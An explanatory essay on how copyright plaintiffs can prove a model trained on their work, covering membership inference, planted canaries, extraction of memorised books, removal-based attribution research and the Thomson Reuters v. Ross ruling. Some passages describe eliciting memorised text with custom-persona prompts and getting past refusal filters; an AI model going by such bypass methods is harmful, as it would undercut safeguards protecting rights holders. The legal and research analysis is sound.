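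Books published after the developer finished collecting data make a flawed comparison set. The model can't have trained on them, but they also mention newer events, products and slang, which are harder for it to predict. A test that separates the old books from the new ones might only be detecting their age. Someone with no access to the model could do the same by looking for references to recent news.

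Rezaei and Liu's *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) also found that membership inference tests frequently flag items that closely resemble a training item but were not in the training set. The paper imagines an investigator presenting a positive result to a judge or jury, and the accused company responding by showing that the same test flags similar items it had never used. For a novelist, the similar items might be an earlier draft, a long review or a fan's retelling.

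Researchers usually score these tests in a way that hides the difficulty of using them in court. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes the usual procedure as a game in which a challenger gives the tester an item either from the training set or from the wider population that the training data came from, and the tester has to guess which. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff picks the book, and nobody provides a set of comparable books that weren't used in training.

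A developer could supply a fair comparison set if it had randomly set aside documents from the same pool before training. But a plaintiff who can get those documents in discovery can probably also get the training set, and her expert can then search it for the novel. Membership inference would be most useful when the developer has deleted its data or the plaintiff hasn't reached discovery, which is also when a fair comparison set is hardest to get.

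### Planted text

Zhang and colleagues also identified methods that can give sound proof. One is to plant special text, sometimes called a canary, before the developer collects its data.

Suppose the novelist has a website. Her computer generates 1,000 random strings of characters in the same format. She picks one at random, hides it on a page of the site and keeps the other 999 secret. When a company later releases a model, her expert measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

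If the company did not train on the page, the model has had no contact with any of the strings. The published one was an arbitrary pick, so it is as likely to finish in 400th place as in first. In general:

p = rank of the published string ÷ number of strings

First place gives p = 1/1,000, and tenth place gives p = 1/100. Because the lottery makes the comparison set fair, the expert doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data or why some strings are easier for the model than others.

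The probability that the company used the page depends partly on how common such use is, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the company is innocent. Suppose there are 10,000 disputes like this one, and the company used the page in 1,000 of them. Its model ranks the string first in 500 of those. In the other 9,000, the string ranks first by luck about 9 times. The company therefore used the page in 500 of the 509 cases where the string ranks first, or about 98 per cent, which would easily satisfy a civil court.

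The novelist would have to leave a dated copy of the full list with a third party before she publishes the string, or the company could accuse her of choosing the winning string afterwards. She would also have to report every test, because if 1,000 authors each test a model that used none of their pages, on average one will get first place by luck. The expert needs the model's probabilities, not just its replies. The Munich judgment mentions that OpenAI's programming interface could provide them, but not every developer offers them.

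Even a perfect result shows only that the training data included the string, perhaps from someone else's copy of the page. It doesn't show that the model can reproduce the novel. A poor result doesn't rule out that the company trained on the page, because its software may have deleted the string as gibberish and kept the rest.

Ordinary works don't have this kind of control. The novelist didn't write many equally good versions of her book, publish one at random and keep the others private. If she wrote alternative versions now, they would differ from the original in ways that affect the model's loss. The model might also have learned the original from quotations. Planting also can't help with works that companies have already collected.

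A news publisher can do something similar without publishing gibberish, by watermarking its text. For each new article, an editor writes two equally natural versions of a sentence and tosses a coin to decide which to print. An expert later checks which version the model assigns a higher probability. If the company didn't use the articles, the printed version should score higher about half the time. It would score higher by chance in at least 16 of 20 articles only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The publisher has to keep the unused sentences, which few publishers had reason to do in the past.

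### Extraction

A plaintiff with an older work has a better chance with extraction, which means getting the model to output the work itself. Zhang and colleagues count it among the sound methods because long matches almost never happen by chance. Even if a model that had never seen a 50-token passage could narrow each token down to two equally likely options, it would produce the exact passage only about once in a quadrillion tries.

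A model can reproduce a passage from a book without having been trained on the book. The passage may be generic, such as a list of the months, or a famous paragraph that the model learned from reviews quoting it. To show that the book was used, an expert therefore needs a long and distinctive passage, and ideally many from different parts of the book.

A model may need many attempts to produce a memorised passage. If each attempt has a probability of 0.01 of producing it, 100 attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of about 0.63. A single success is still proof that the model memorised the text, even after 99 or so failures, because a model without the passage in its weights would have failed essentially every time.

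If the developer has published the weights, an expert can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce a passage, without sampling until it does. She gives the model the start of the passage, reads off the probability of each correct next token, and multiplies those probabilities together. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) developed a technique for measuring memorisation of books and applied it to 200 books and 14 open-weight models in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part.

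However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the book's first few words, it could produce almost the whole text nearly word for word, with no randomness involved.

These results undermine the broad claims that both sides make in court. A developer can't credibly say that language models only learn general patterns and never retain books. Because memorisation varies with the book and the model, a novelist can't use the *Harry Potter* result as evidence about her own novel and needs tests of her book on the model she is suing over. This could complicate a class action on behalf of thousands of authors if the claim depends on the model having kept their books.

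Failure to extract a book from a model is also only weak evidence that the developer did not use it. The developer may have trained the model on the book, but the model may have kept too little of it to reproduce. Extraction does not help when a new story copies no passage and the dispute is about which works influenced it.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test than open-weight models. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, and the company may have trained the chatbot to refuse requests for copyrighted text or added a filter that blocks it. If an expert's prompts don't produce the text, she can't tell whether the model lacks it or the safeguards blocked it. A court could order the company to let her test the model with the filter off. GEMA didn't need such an order because ChatGPT answered its simple questions with recognisable lyrics.

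### When the prompt is unusual

Developers often object that the plaintiff's own prompting produced the evidence. OpenAI told the Munich court that GEMA had tried its prompts repeatedly until they worked. It also objected to the customised chatbots, whose instructions said they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. OpenAI argued that this had steered the model away from neutral behaviour, and that the user alone made any copy because the prompt determined the output. According to the law firm CMS, Suno similarly argued that its outputs were based mainly on GEMA's prompts.

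American fair use law gives developers a related argument. In October 2026 Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, offered a brief supporting neither side in the New York litigation against OpenAI. He contends in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that a court should judge whether a use is transformative by the model's outputs "under realistic conditions". If ordinary users never receive the books, a passage that an expert obtained with great effort is weak evidence of what the product is for.

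GEMA answered that its prompts contained no lyrics. A question that gives only the title of "Männer" can't supply its verses, so they must have come from the model. GEMA also rejected any comparison with a neutral recording service, which copies whatever the customer selects. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the training and decided which filters to use, and it advertised ChatGPT with the words "Get answers".

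The court agreed with GEMA about these particular prompts because OpenAI ran the models, had trained them on the lyrics and was responsible for their architecture and for the memorisation, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. But under the headnotes to the judgment, responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output. A plaintiff in Munich who needs an elaborate trick to get past a filter could therefore lose the claim about outputs.

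Whether an unusual prompt should count against the developer depends on what the plaintiff is trying to prove. Text produced by such a prompt is usually fair evidence that the model kept the work, because a prompt can't put a chapter into the weights. It is not fair evidence if the prompt contains the passage, or if the plaintiff's expert corrects the model line by line until the text matches. The expert should therefore hand over every prompt, including those that failed, so that the other side can check where the words came from.

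The same evidence is much weaker proof of how often readers get the text. If a prompt produces the text once in 100 tries on average, an expert who runs it 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting the text at least once. An expert who runs a one-in-10,000 prompt 10,000 times has about the same chance. Both experts can show the court the same page, but an ordinary user who typed the second prompt once would be 100 times less likely to see it than one who typed the first. Few ordinary users would type such a prompt at all. To estimate how many readers received the text instead of buying it, an expert needs a sample of real users' conversations, which only the developer can provide.

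## The MIT removal experiment: tracing an output to the work behind it

Suppose a photographer has proved that a company trained an image generator on her work. She then finds an output that looks like one of her photographs and wants to show that it came from that photograph. She needs this link to claim that the output itself infringes her copyright. A scheme that paid artists for each output would also need to link outputs to specific works.

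An obvious test is to take her work out of the training data and see whether the output changes. Dai and Gifford (2026), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran that test on a large scale in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They found that when a model has enough training data, removing any one picture, or everything by one artist, often leaves the output almost unchanged. They conclude that nobody can attribute such an output to a single work or artist. Their measurements are good evidence about their models, but it is much less clear that an unchanged output shows the removed work was not a cause. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, rejects that inference in some cases.

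### Estimating the effect of one work

Researchers call the difference that one work makes its leave-one-out effect. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines it as:

effect of work i = V(model trained without i) − V(model trained on everything)

V is any number that describes the output, such as how probable the model makes a particular image. Measuring the effect directly takes a new training run for every work, so most methods of training data attribution estimate it instead. The best known use influence functions. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, give a formula for removing one work that comes down to:

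change in V ≈ (1/N) × ∇V · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

N is the number of training items and ℓᵢ is the model's error on work i. The last term, ∇ℓᵢ, is the slope of that error for each weight, and it shows the direction in which training on the work moved the weights. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the finished weights. Its inverse converts the slope into the distance the weights move, because they move further where the error is nearly flat. ∇V shows how much the output changes when the weights move.

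Suppose a model with one weight learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, so its finished weight is 4. If the error on each number is half the squared distance from the weight, the slope for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the weight by −6/4, or −1.5, to 2.5. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the formula correctly predicts that the weight will fall but underestimates the drop by 0.5.

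Neural networks make the estimate less reliable. The method assumes a training error with a single lowest point, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that its results in deep learning are brittle, changing with the network's settings. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it as well. A plaintiff has a more basic problem. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods need either the model's internal gradients or retraining, and that outsiders can't access a proprietary model's gradients or retrain it.

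Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining models on random halves of the data and comparing the resulting changes with the method's ranking of them. They also retrained models without the 2 or 10 per cent of images that the method rated most influential. Their method beat earlier ones at finding influential images but did not accurately predict how large the changes would be. They write that more work is needed for uses that require numerical accuracy, such as copyright infringement. An opposing lawyer would read that passage to a judge deciding whether to admit the method under Rule 702.

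A more recent method works backwards from the output. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) copy the model and train the copy to forget one generated image. They also train it on the training set so that it keeps its other abilities. They then look for the training images on which the copy has become worse, and treat these as the likely influences on the generated image.

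To test this, they took 20 generated images, removed the top 2 per cent of training images for each, and retrained the model from scratch. They ran the test six times and compared the results with random removals. Their score is the chance that a targeted removal changed an output more than a random removal changed another, so guessing would score 0.5. The method averaged 0.90 on a set of small photographs, 0.84 on paintings and 0.76 on captioned photographs. The best earlier methods scored 0.79, 0.76 and 0.72.

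These are good results, but 2 per cent of a 50,000-image training set is 1,000 images, so a photographer who owns one of them learns very little about her own picture.

### Switching off part of a model

Dai and Gifford avoided estimates by building a model from which they could remove a work. They used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to pictures. To make a new image, a diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

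Their model is an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained on a different subset of the data. At every step of generation, the ensemble averages the models' predictions. To remove an artist, the researchers switch off every model trained on her work and generate the image again from the same starting noise and the same prompt, if any.

The slices have to overlap in a particular way, or removing one artist would remove others too. Here is a small version with six artists and four parts:

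| Artist | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | no | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes | no |
| E | no | yes | no | yes |
| F | no | no | yes | yes |

To remove A, the researchers switch off parts 1 and 2. Parts 3 and 4 have never processed A's pictures, but together they trained on everyone else's. This works for any artist because each has a different combination of the same number of parts.

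The number of combinations grows quickly as parts are added. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, mostly used 22 parts, each trained on about half the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 parts out of 22, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands.

The removal is exact in that the remaining parts contain nothing learned from the removed files, but it does not give the same model as retraining. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) notes that it leaves a smaller ensemble than one retrained without the work. Some of the change in an output may therefore come from losing half the parts. That would make outputs look more dependent on single works, so it can't explain why the researchers found so little dependence. It could still distort the comparison between small and large training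 sets, so they also needed to check it by ordinary retraining.

### The counterfactual radius

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed every unit of training data in turn, where a unit was one picture, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. They call the largest change that any single removal produced the counterfactual radius:

radius = the largest value of d(original image, image without unit i), over all units i

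Here d is the distance between two images. The researchers measured it from the pixels and with software that compares what the images show. If removing three artists in turn changes an image by 2, 5 and 1, its radius is 5, the largest of the three changes.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and paintings. The average radius fell with the size of the training set, roughly as a power law:

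average radius ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ

Each time the number of images, N, grows tenfold, the radius shrinks by about the same proportion. The fit was good for pixel distances (R² = 0.85) and looser for the comparison of content (R² = 0.59). The researchers call this decline "attribution decay".

One picture is a smaller share of a larger set, so some decline in the radius is unsurprising. To test whether this explained the whole decline, the researchers divided collections of digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out about the same share of the data at every size. The radius still fell as the collections grew. It also fell in models that take text prompts, and when the researchers held constant the number of times each image was used in training.

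For the retraining check, they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, using sets of 256 and 1,024 images of handwritten digits. For each set, they trained one model on all the images and one with each image left out in turn. The radius was again significantly smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the ensemble design did not create the effect, although the check covers only very small sets of very simple pictures.

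The result for whole artists rests on less evidence, because only two of the 24 ensembles treated an artist as the unit. One trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000 from a different collection, so they differed in more than size. An artist's lawyer could reasonably ask for the same test on larger and smaller samples of one collection.

Whether an output is "unattributable" also depends on how much change counts. In a test with pure black and white digits, only 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed identical through every removal. The others changed, though a person might not notice. A court would have to decide whether the change affected anything that copyright protects, which a distance formula can't determine.

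Other experiments had similar results. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with enough data, the probability of generating a given image barely depended on which half of the training set they removed. Dai and Gifford explain that attribution methods can still score well because researchers usually test them by removing large groups of influential images. Removing a whole group can change the output a great deal even when removing any single image in it would not.

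### Resemblance as evidence

Without access to the model, the photographer would probably put her picture beside the output and let the jury compare them. Dai and Gifford tested a simple version of this. They matched each output to the most similar training picture, removed that picture's unit, and generated the image again. If the new image still matched the removed picture best, they counted the match as a false attribution, after adjusting for chance:

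false attribution rate = p₁ ÷ p₂

p₁ is how often the match stays the same after the matched unit is removed, and p₂ is how often it does after an unrelated unit is removed. If p₁ is 72 per cent and p₂ is 90 per cent, the rate is 80 per cent.

The rate rose with the size of the training set. In the model trained on 1,336 artworks, one output was closest to *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's work changed the output significantly. In the model trained on 50,000, another output was closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged. Murata and colleagues also found resemblance misleading in their own models. When they used similarity scores to assign credit, most of it went to sources unrelated to the prompt.

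Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the image-licensing trade, describes the rate as rising towards 1.0 and advises creators to stop building cases on resemblance. The advice goes too far, because the experiment matched every output to its nearest picture, however distant. A plaintiff would choose an output that was strikingly close to her own work, and the average rate doesn't measure how often a match that close is wrong. The calculation also treats a picture as irrelevant whenever removing it changes nothing, which may be a mistake if another picture in the training set could have the same effect on the output.

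### Unnecessary alone, necessary together

Dai and Gifford base their definition of a cause on the philosopher David Lewis's paper "Causation" (1973). An output is attributable to a work if leaving the work out, with everything else equal, would have changed the output. This is close to the legal but-for test. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) quotes Dai's argument that if the output doesn't change, "that piece of data didn't affect the output".

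Suppose three photographers have each published a picture of the same remote lighthouse, and a model can draw it recognisably if it trains on at least two of them:

| Photographs in the training data | Can the model draw the lighthouse? |
|---|---|
| All three | yes |
| Any two | yes |
| Any one | no |
| None | no |

If a company removes only one of the three photographs, whichever it is, the model still draws the lighthouse. By Dai and Gifford's definition, the image is therefore not attributable to any of them, even though the model could not have drawn the lighthouse with all three removed.

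Murata and colleagues produced this effect with an image generator. Their model has a separate component for each source of training data, and they gave each of two invented characters a second, near-duplicate source. With every source present, an automated judge recognised the requested character in 75 per cent of images. Removing one of a character's two sources left the rate at 73 or 76 per cent, depending on which they removed, while removing both reduced it to zero.

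Lewis left such cases out of his 1973 paper, saying he had no firm opinion about them. Dai and Gifford's 2024 paper likewise says that they did not consider removing several sources together, and the 2026 paper says that its findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decay happens because training sets repeat important features across many pictures. If so, that repetition is a reason not to treat each picture as irrelevant.

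### Two fires and a parked car

Lawyers call a harm overdetermined when more than enough causes were present to produce it. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire would have done the damage alone, neither was a but-for cause. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage.

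The substantial factor test gives a sensible result for the fires, but it doesn't define how large a factor must be. Many legal scholars prefer a test that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) and Richard Wright later named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

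The first lighthouse photograph passes this test. It and the second photograph are together enough for the model to draw the lighthouse, but the second would not be enough alone. The same reasoning applies to the other two photographs, so all three are causes. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, has a very similar example. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Any two would have been enough, so no single person was necessary, but the *Restatement* treats each as a factual cause.

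However, NESS can count too many pictures as causes. If an output depends slightly on a million pictures, nearly all of them may belong to some sufficient set. The *Restatement* deals with this by excluding liability for trivial contributions. The photographer's claim would then depend on whether her picture was one of a few that could replace one another or one of a million that each helped a little. Removing one picture at a time can't distinguish these cases, because both produce a tiny radius.

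Removing works in groups could distinguish them. If the lighthouse disappears when the company removes three photographs, each made a large contribution. *GUDA* (2026) describes a method for estimating, without full retraining, the effect of a group of works, such as all those in one artistic style. The photographer's expert should therefore ask the company to remove her picture along with its copies and close substitutes.

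A court might reject a NESS argument. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a criminal case about a death after the use of several drugs, the US Supreme Court read the words "results from" in a federal statute as normally requiring but-for cause. The same year, in *Paroline v. United States*, it was more flexible about a man who possessed abuse images that thousands of others had also viewed. The victim's losses would have been much the same without him, but the Court did not excuse him from paying for that reason. It told trial judges to set an amount that reflected a defendant's relative role in causing the losses.

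The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to calculate such shares. It averages the difference a work makes over every possible order of adding the works to the training set. In the lighthouse example, each photograph gets one third. Murata and colleagues calculated these values for their own models, which they had built to let them test any combination of sources. Calculating them exactly for an ordinary commercial model would require retraining it many times.

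### Denying access to a work

Direct evidence of copying is rare, so American courts let a copyright owner prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are suspiciously similar. Copyright law does not use the but-for test to decide whether someone copied. The defendant can answer that it created its version independently. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", as long as the developer collected enough data for attribution decay to appear.

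They cite an article about *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a dispute over the microcode that controls a processor. NEC had an engineer with no access to Intel's code write a version from scratch. Its resemblance to Intel's helped NEC show that the similarities came from what the microcode had to do. A model with a work removed could provide similar evidence. If it makes the same image, the developer can argue that the work was not the source.

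This is evidence of independent creation. The developer plainly had access to the work, because the original model trained on it. The evidence is good only if the remaining data is also free of the work. Kaptur notes that removing one file leaves a well-known work's reproductions, crops and descriptions in the data. For *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* in *The Art Newspaper*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called the case speculative, but said a model might still produce something like the painting from traces elsewhere in the data, such as parodies. Copying a work through a reproduction still counts as copying, so that output would not clear the developer.

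Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gave a similar example, in which a developer removes all of Picasso's work and the output still resembles a Picasso. The remaining data might include his imitators, or enough other modern art for a model to produce a similar picture without them. Only the second explanation suggests independent creation, and copyright does not protect a style either way.

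James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious. In MIT's article he says that if attribution worked, it would show whether a similarity came from "copying or coincidence". He thinks the paper gives reason to expect that attribution will fail for interesting models, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. On this view, a failed removal test doesn't favour either side, because the test can't show whether the model copied.

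Dai and Gifford also suggest that a developer could keep generating images until one has a very small radius, and release only that one. Gifford told MIT that companies should redesign their models to do this if they want to claim that their outputs are not derivative. The guarantee would cover only the removal of one unit at a time, so an image that closely copied a photograph could still pass if another unit contained a near-identical one.

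### From the laboratory to a commercial model

Some outputs remain traceable at any scale. Dai and Gifford accept that commercial models trained on about a billion images can still produce near-identical copies of training pictures, in about one in a million outputs. At that rate, a service that makes ten million images a day would produce about ten copies daily. These copies are also the outputs a plaintiff is most likely to take to court.

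A billion images is about 6,000 times as many as the largest set in the experiment. The power law suggests that the radius keeps shrinking, but data from the web also differs in containing many repeats of famous pictures, which encourage memorisation. Commercial developers usually train a single model on all their data, so a company using the removal test in court would have to retrain its model, or build an ensemble and persuade the judge that the ensemble behaves like the product.

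The prompt also affects whether an output can be traced to particular works. Dai and Gifford tested text prompts on celebrity photographs, not on the artworks. A user of a commercial generator can ask for a particular character or a living artist's style by name, which may make the output depend heavily on a few captioned works. In Murata and colleagues' main experiment, each invented character had only one source, and removing that source made the character disappear from every image. When they removed an artist whose subjects another artist also covered, the other artist's work usually supplied those subjects instead. Their design gives each source its own component, so it probably makes the dependence stronger than in an ordinary model. It still shows that an output can be traced when the prompt asks for something only one source supplies.

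The experiment did not include language models, so its figures can't be applied directly to chatbots. Dai and Gifford think attribution decay is likely in language models too, because redundancy comes from the data and not from the type of model. MIT's article calls this an open question.

Even a perfect removal test would not resolve a claim about the copies made for training. In *Raw Story*, the Second Circuit found an injury in such copies. A company that copied the photographer's work to train its model would still need a defence such as fair use. Dai told Yavuz that the result is ironic for people who regard training as infringement, because "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

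## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: market harm from a direct competitor

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence. Ross was a start-up that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's database, Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters won at summary judgment without having to trace any of Ross's answers back to its own work, and the result did not depend on how many customers it had lost.

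### How the headnotes became training data

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask legal questions in plain language instead of using keywords. Their program searched about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy, and returned the passages that best answered the question, without writing any text of its own.

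The program first had to learn which passages answer which questions. To teach it this, according to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Ross hired a company called LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, each labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

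LegalEase and a subcontractor, Morae Global, used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to write the questions. A headnote is a short note in which a Westlaw editor explains one point of law from an opinion, with a link to the corresponding passage. The passage that the memos labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross's program was learning from the editors' choice of passages as well as their wording.

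Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence and bought the memos after it refused. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its service the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

### Comparing three texts

Thomson Reuters could prove the copying without testing the model, because people had copied the headnotes into memos that a judge could read. But headnotes often closely follow the opinion's wording, so when a memo question matched both, its writer might have taken the words from the opinion, which would have been legal.

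Suppose a judge writes that a defendant who "twice heard about the broken stair cannot now plead surprise", and the headnote reads, "A landlord with notice of a defect may not rely on ignorance of it." If the memo contains the question "May a landlord with notice of a defect rely on ignorance of it?", the wording almost certainly came from the headnote.

Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions, and those questions differed significantly from the opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge in Delaware, then compared the texts himself. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Breaking court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI* explains that he didn't need an expert to decide whether they matched. He concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes.

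On appeal, Ross did not dispute that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for what they did.

### Originality

Ross argued that the headnotes were not original enough for copyright to protect them, but the Third Circuit held that they were. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court reasoned that an editor had to decide which points of law mattered and how to express them. The court left open whether copyright would protect a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did.

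The three-way comparison therefore helped Thomson Reuters in two ways. When a headnote differed from the opinion, it was easier to identify as the source of a memo question, and the difference was also evidence that the editor had contributed something original.

### The fair use factors

In 2023 Bibas left fair use for a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. He then allowed an early appeal on originality and fair use, calling both questions "hard under existing precedent" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal*, 2026). The Third Circuit reached the same result but disagreed with him on one factor. The table draws on Klehr Harrison's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects* for his ruling and on Brinsa for the appeal.

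| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount used | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

On the first factor, Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only to train its program. The judges accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But they considered the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law.

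Earlier courts had allowed some copying that the public never sees. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Bibas for barely explaining why Ross's case was different. The Third Circuit explained the difference more fully. Google had scanned whole libraries to build a book search tool, but searching serves a different purpose from reading, and the tool could lead people to buy the books. In a series of software cases, copying had been necessary to reach parts of a program that copyright doesn't protect. Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

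The disagreement over the third factor affects what evidence future plaintiffs will need. Bibas asked how much of the copied material reached the public, and found that the factor favored Ross because none did. The Third Circuit asked whether Ross had copied more than it needed and held that it had. The judges rejected Ross's argument that it had taken only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, partly because they treated each headnote as a complete work.

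Under Bibas's approach, a developer can win this factor if its product never displays the copied text. The Third Circuit's approach allows a plaintiff to win it with evidence about the training data and the developer's alternatives, which should help plaintiffs who can't get the developer's output logs.

### Proof of market harm

The fourth fair use factor covers potential markets as well as existing ones, so a court can find harm before anyone has counted lost sales. Judge Bibas described the actual market as "obvious: legal-research platforms" (quoted in Sookman 2025, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*).

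Much of the evidence came from Ross itself. It ran advertisements comparing itself directly with Westlaw and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped customers would use it instead of Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that one judge at the June 2026 hearing pointed to Ross's marketing as evidence of substitution, and that Thomson Reuters claimed to have lost subscribers and licence revenue.

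Earlier in 2026 the same appeals court had decided a case with much weaker evidence of market harm. A company called UpCodes had published technical standards that governments had adopted into law, and the non-profit that wrote them sued. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* explains that the trial judge found the effect on the market for the standards "at best equivocal" and thought UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defence. The Third Circuit upheld the judge's refusal to order UpCodes to stop publishing the standards.

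Thomson Reuters also benefited because Ross had the burden of proving fair use. Bibas, writing for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, required Ross to produce evidence that its copying would not harm Thomson Reuters's markets, and he concluded that Ross had not produced enough. The lawyers argued about the burden again on appeal, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, but the appeals court left his judgment in place.

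Thomson Reuters did not have to measure its loss for this ruling. In summarizing its reasons, the Third Circuit relied on the fact that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The size of the loss could matter when a court sets damages, but the owner of a registered copyright can usually choose statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, instead of proving what it lost.

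### The market for training data

Bibas also found harm to a second market, the sale of data for training legal AI systems. In 2023 he had wanted a jury to consider whether Thomson Reuters would ever train AI tools on its headnotes or sell the headnotes for that purpose. By 2025 he thought an effect on a potential market was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools on the data.

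There was some evidence that such a market could exist. Ross wanted a licence and, when it could not get one, paid LegalEase for the memos. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw, which showed that they were useful as training data.

Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence, so it is hard to argue that Ross's copying deprived it of a sale it was willing to make. Its better argument is that the refusal was a commercial choice that kept useful data from a competitor, and that the copying took away this advantage. Courts have sometimes protected such choices. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit found harm to the market for books based on the television series *Seinfeld*, although the copyright owner had shown little interest in publishing any.

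Counting lost licence fees as market harm can also be circular. Almost any copier could have paid for permission, so if the unpaid fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner, even when the use ought to be free. Courts therefore usually count lost fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Ross's attempt to buy a licence is some evidence of such a market, but limited evidence because it shows only one interested buyer.

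The claim of direct competition avoids this problem, because Thomson Reuters loses money when a law firm cancels Westlaw, whether or not anyone sells training data. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit decided the fourth factor for Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The ruling therefore helps a plaintiff who has lost customers much more than one who has lost only a possible licence fee.

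### Would Ross have competed anyway?

Ross's plan to take Westlaw's customers doesn't prove that the copied headnotes helped it win them. If LegalEase had written its questions from the free opinions, Ross might have built an equally good search engine, and the same law firms might have switched. In that case the copying would not be a but-for cause of the lost subscriptions.

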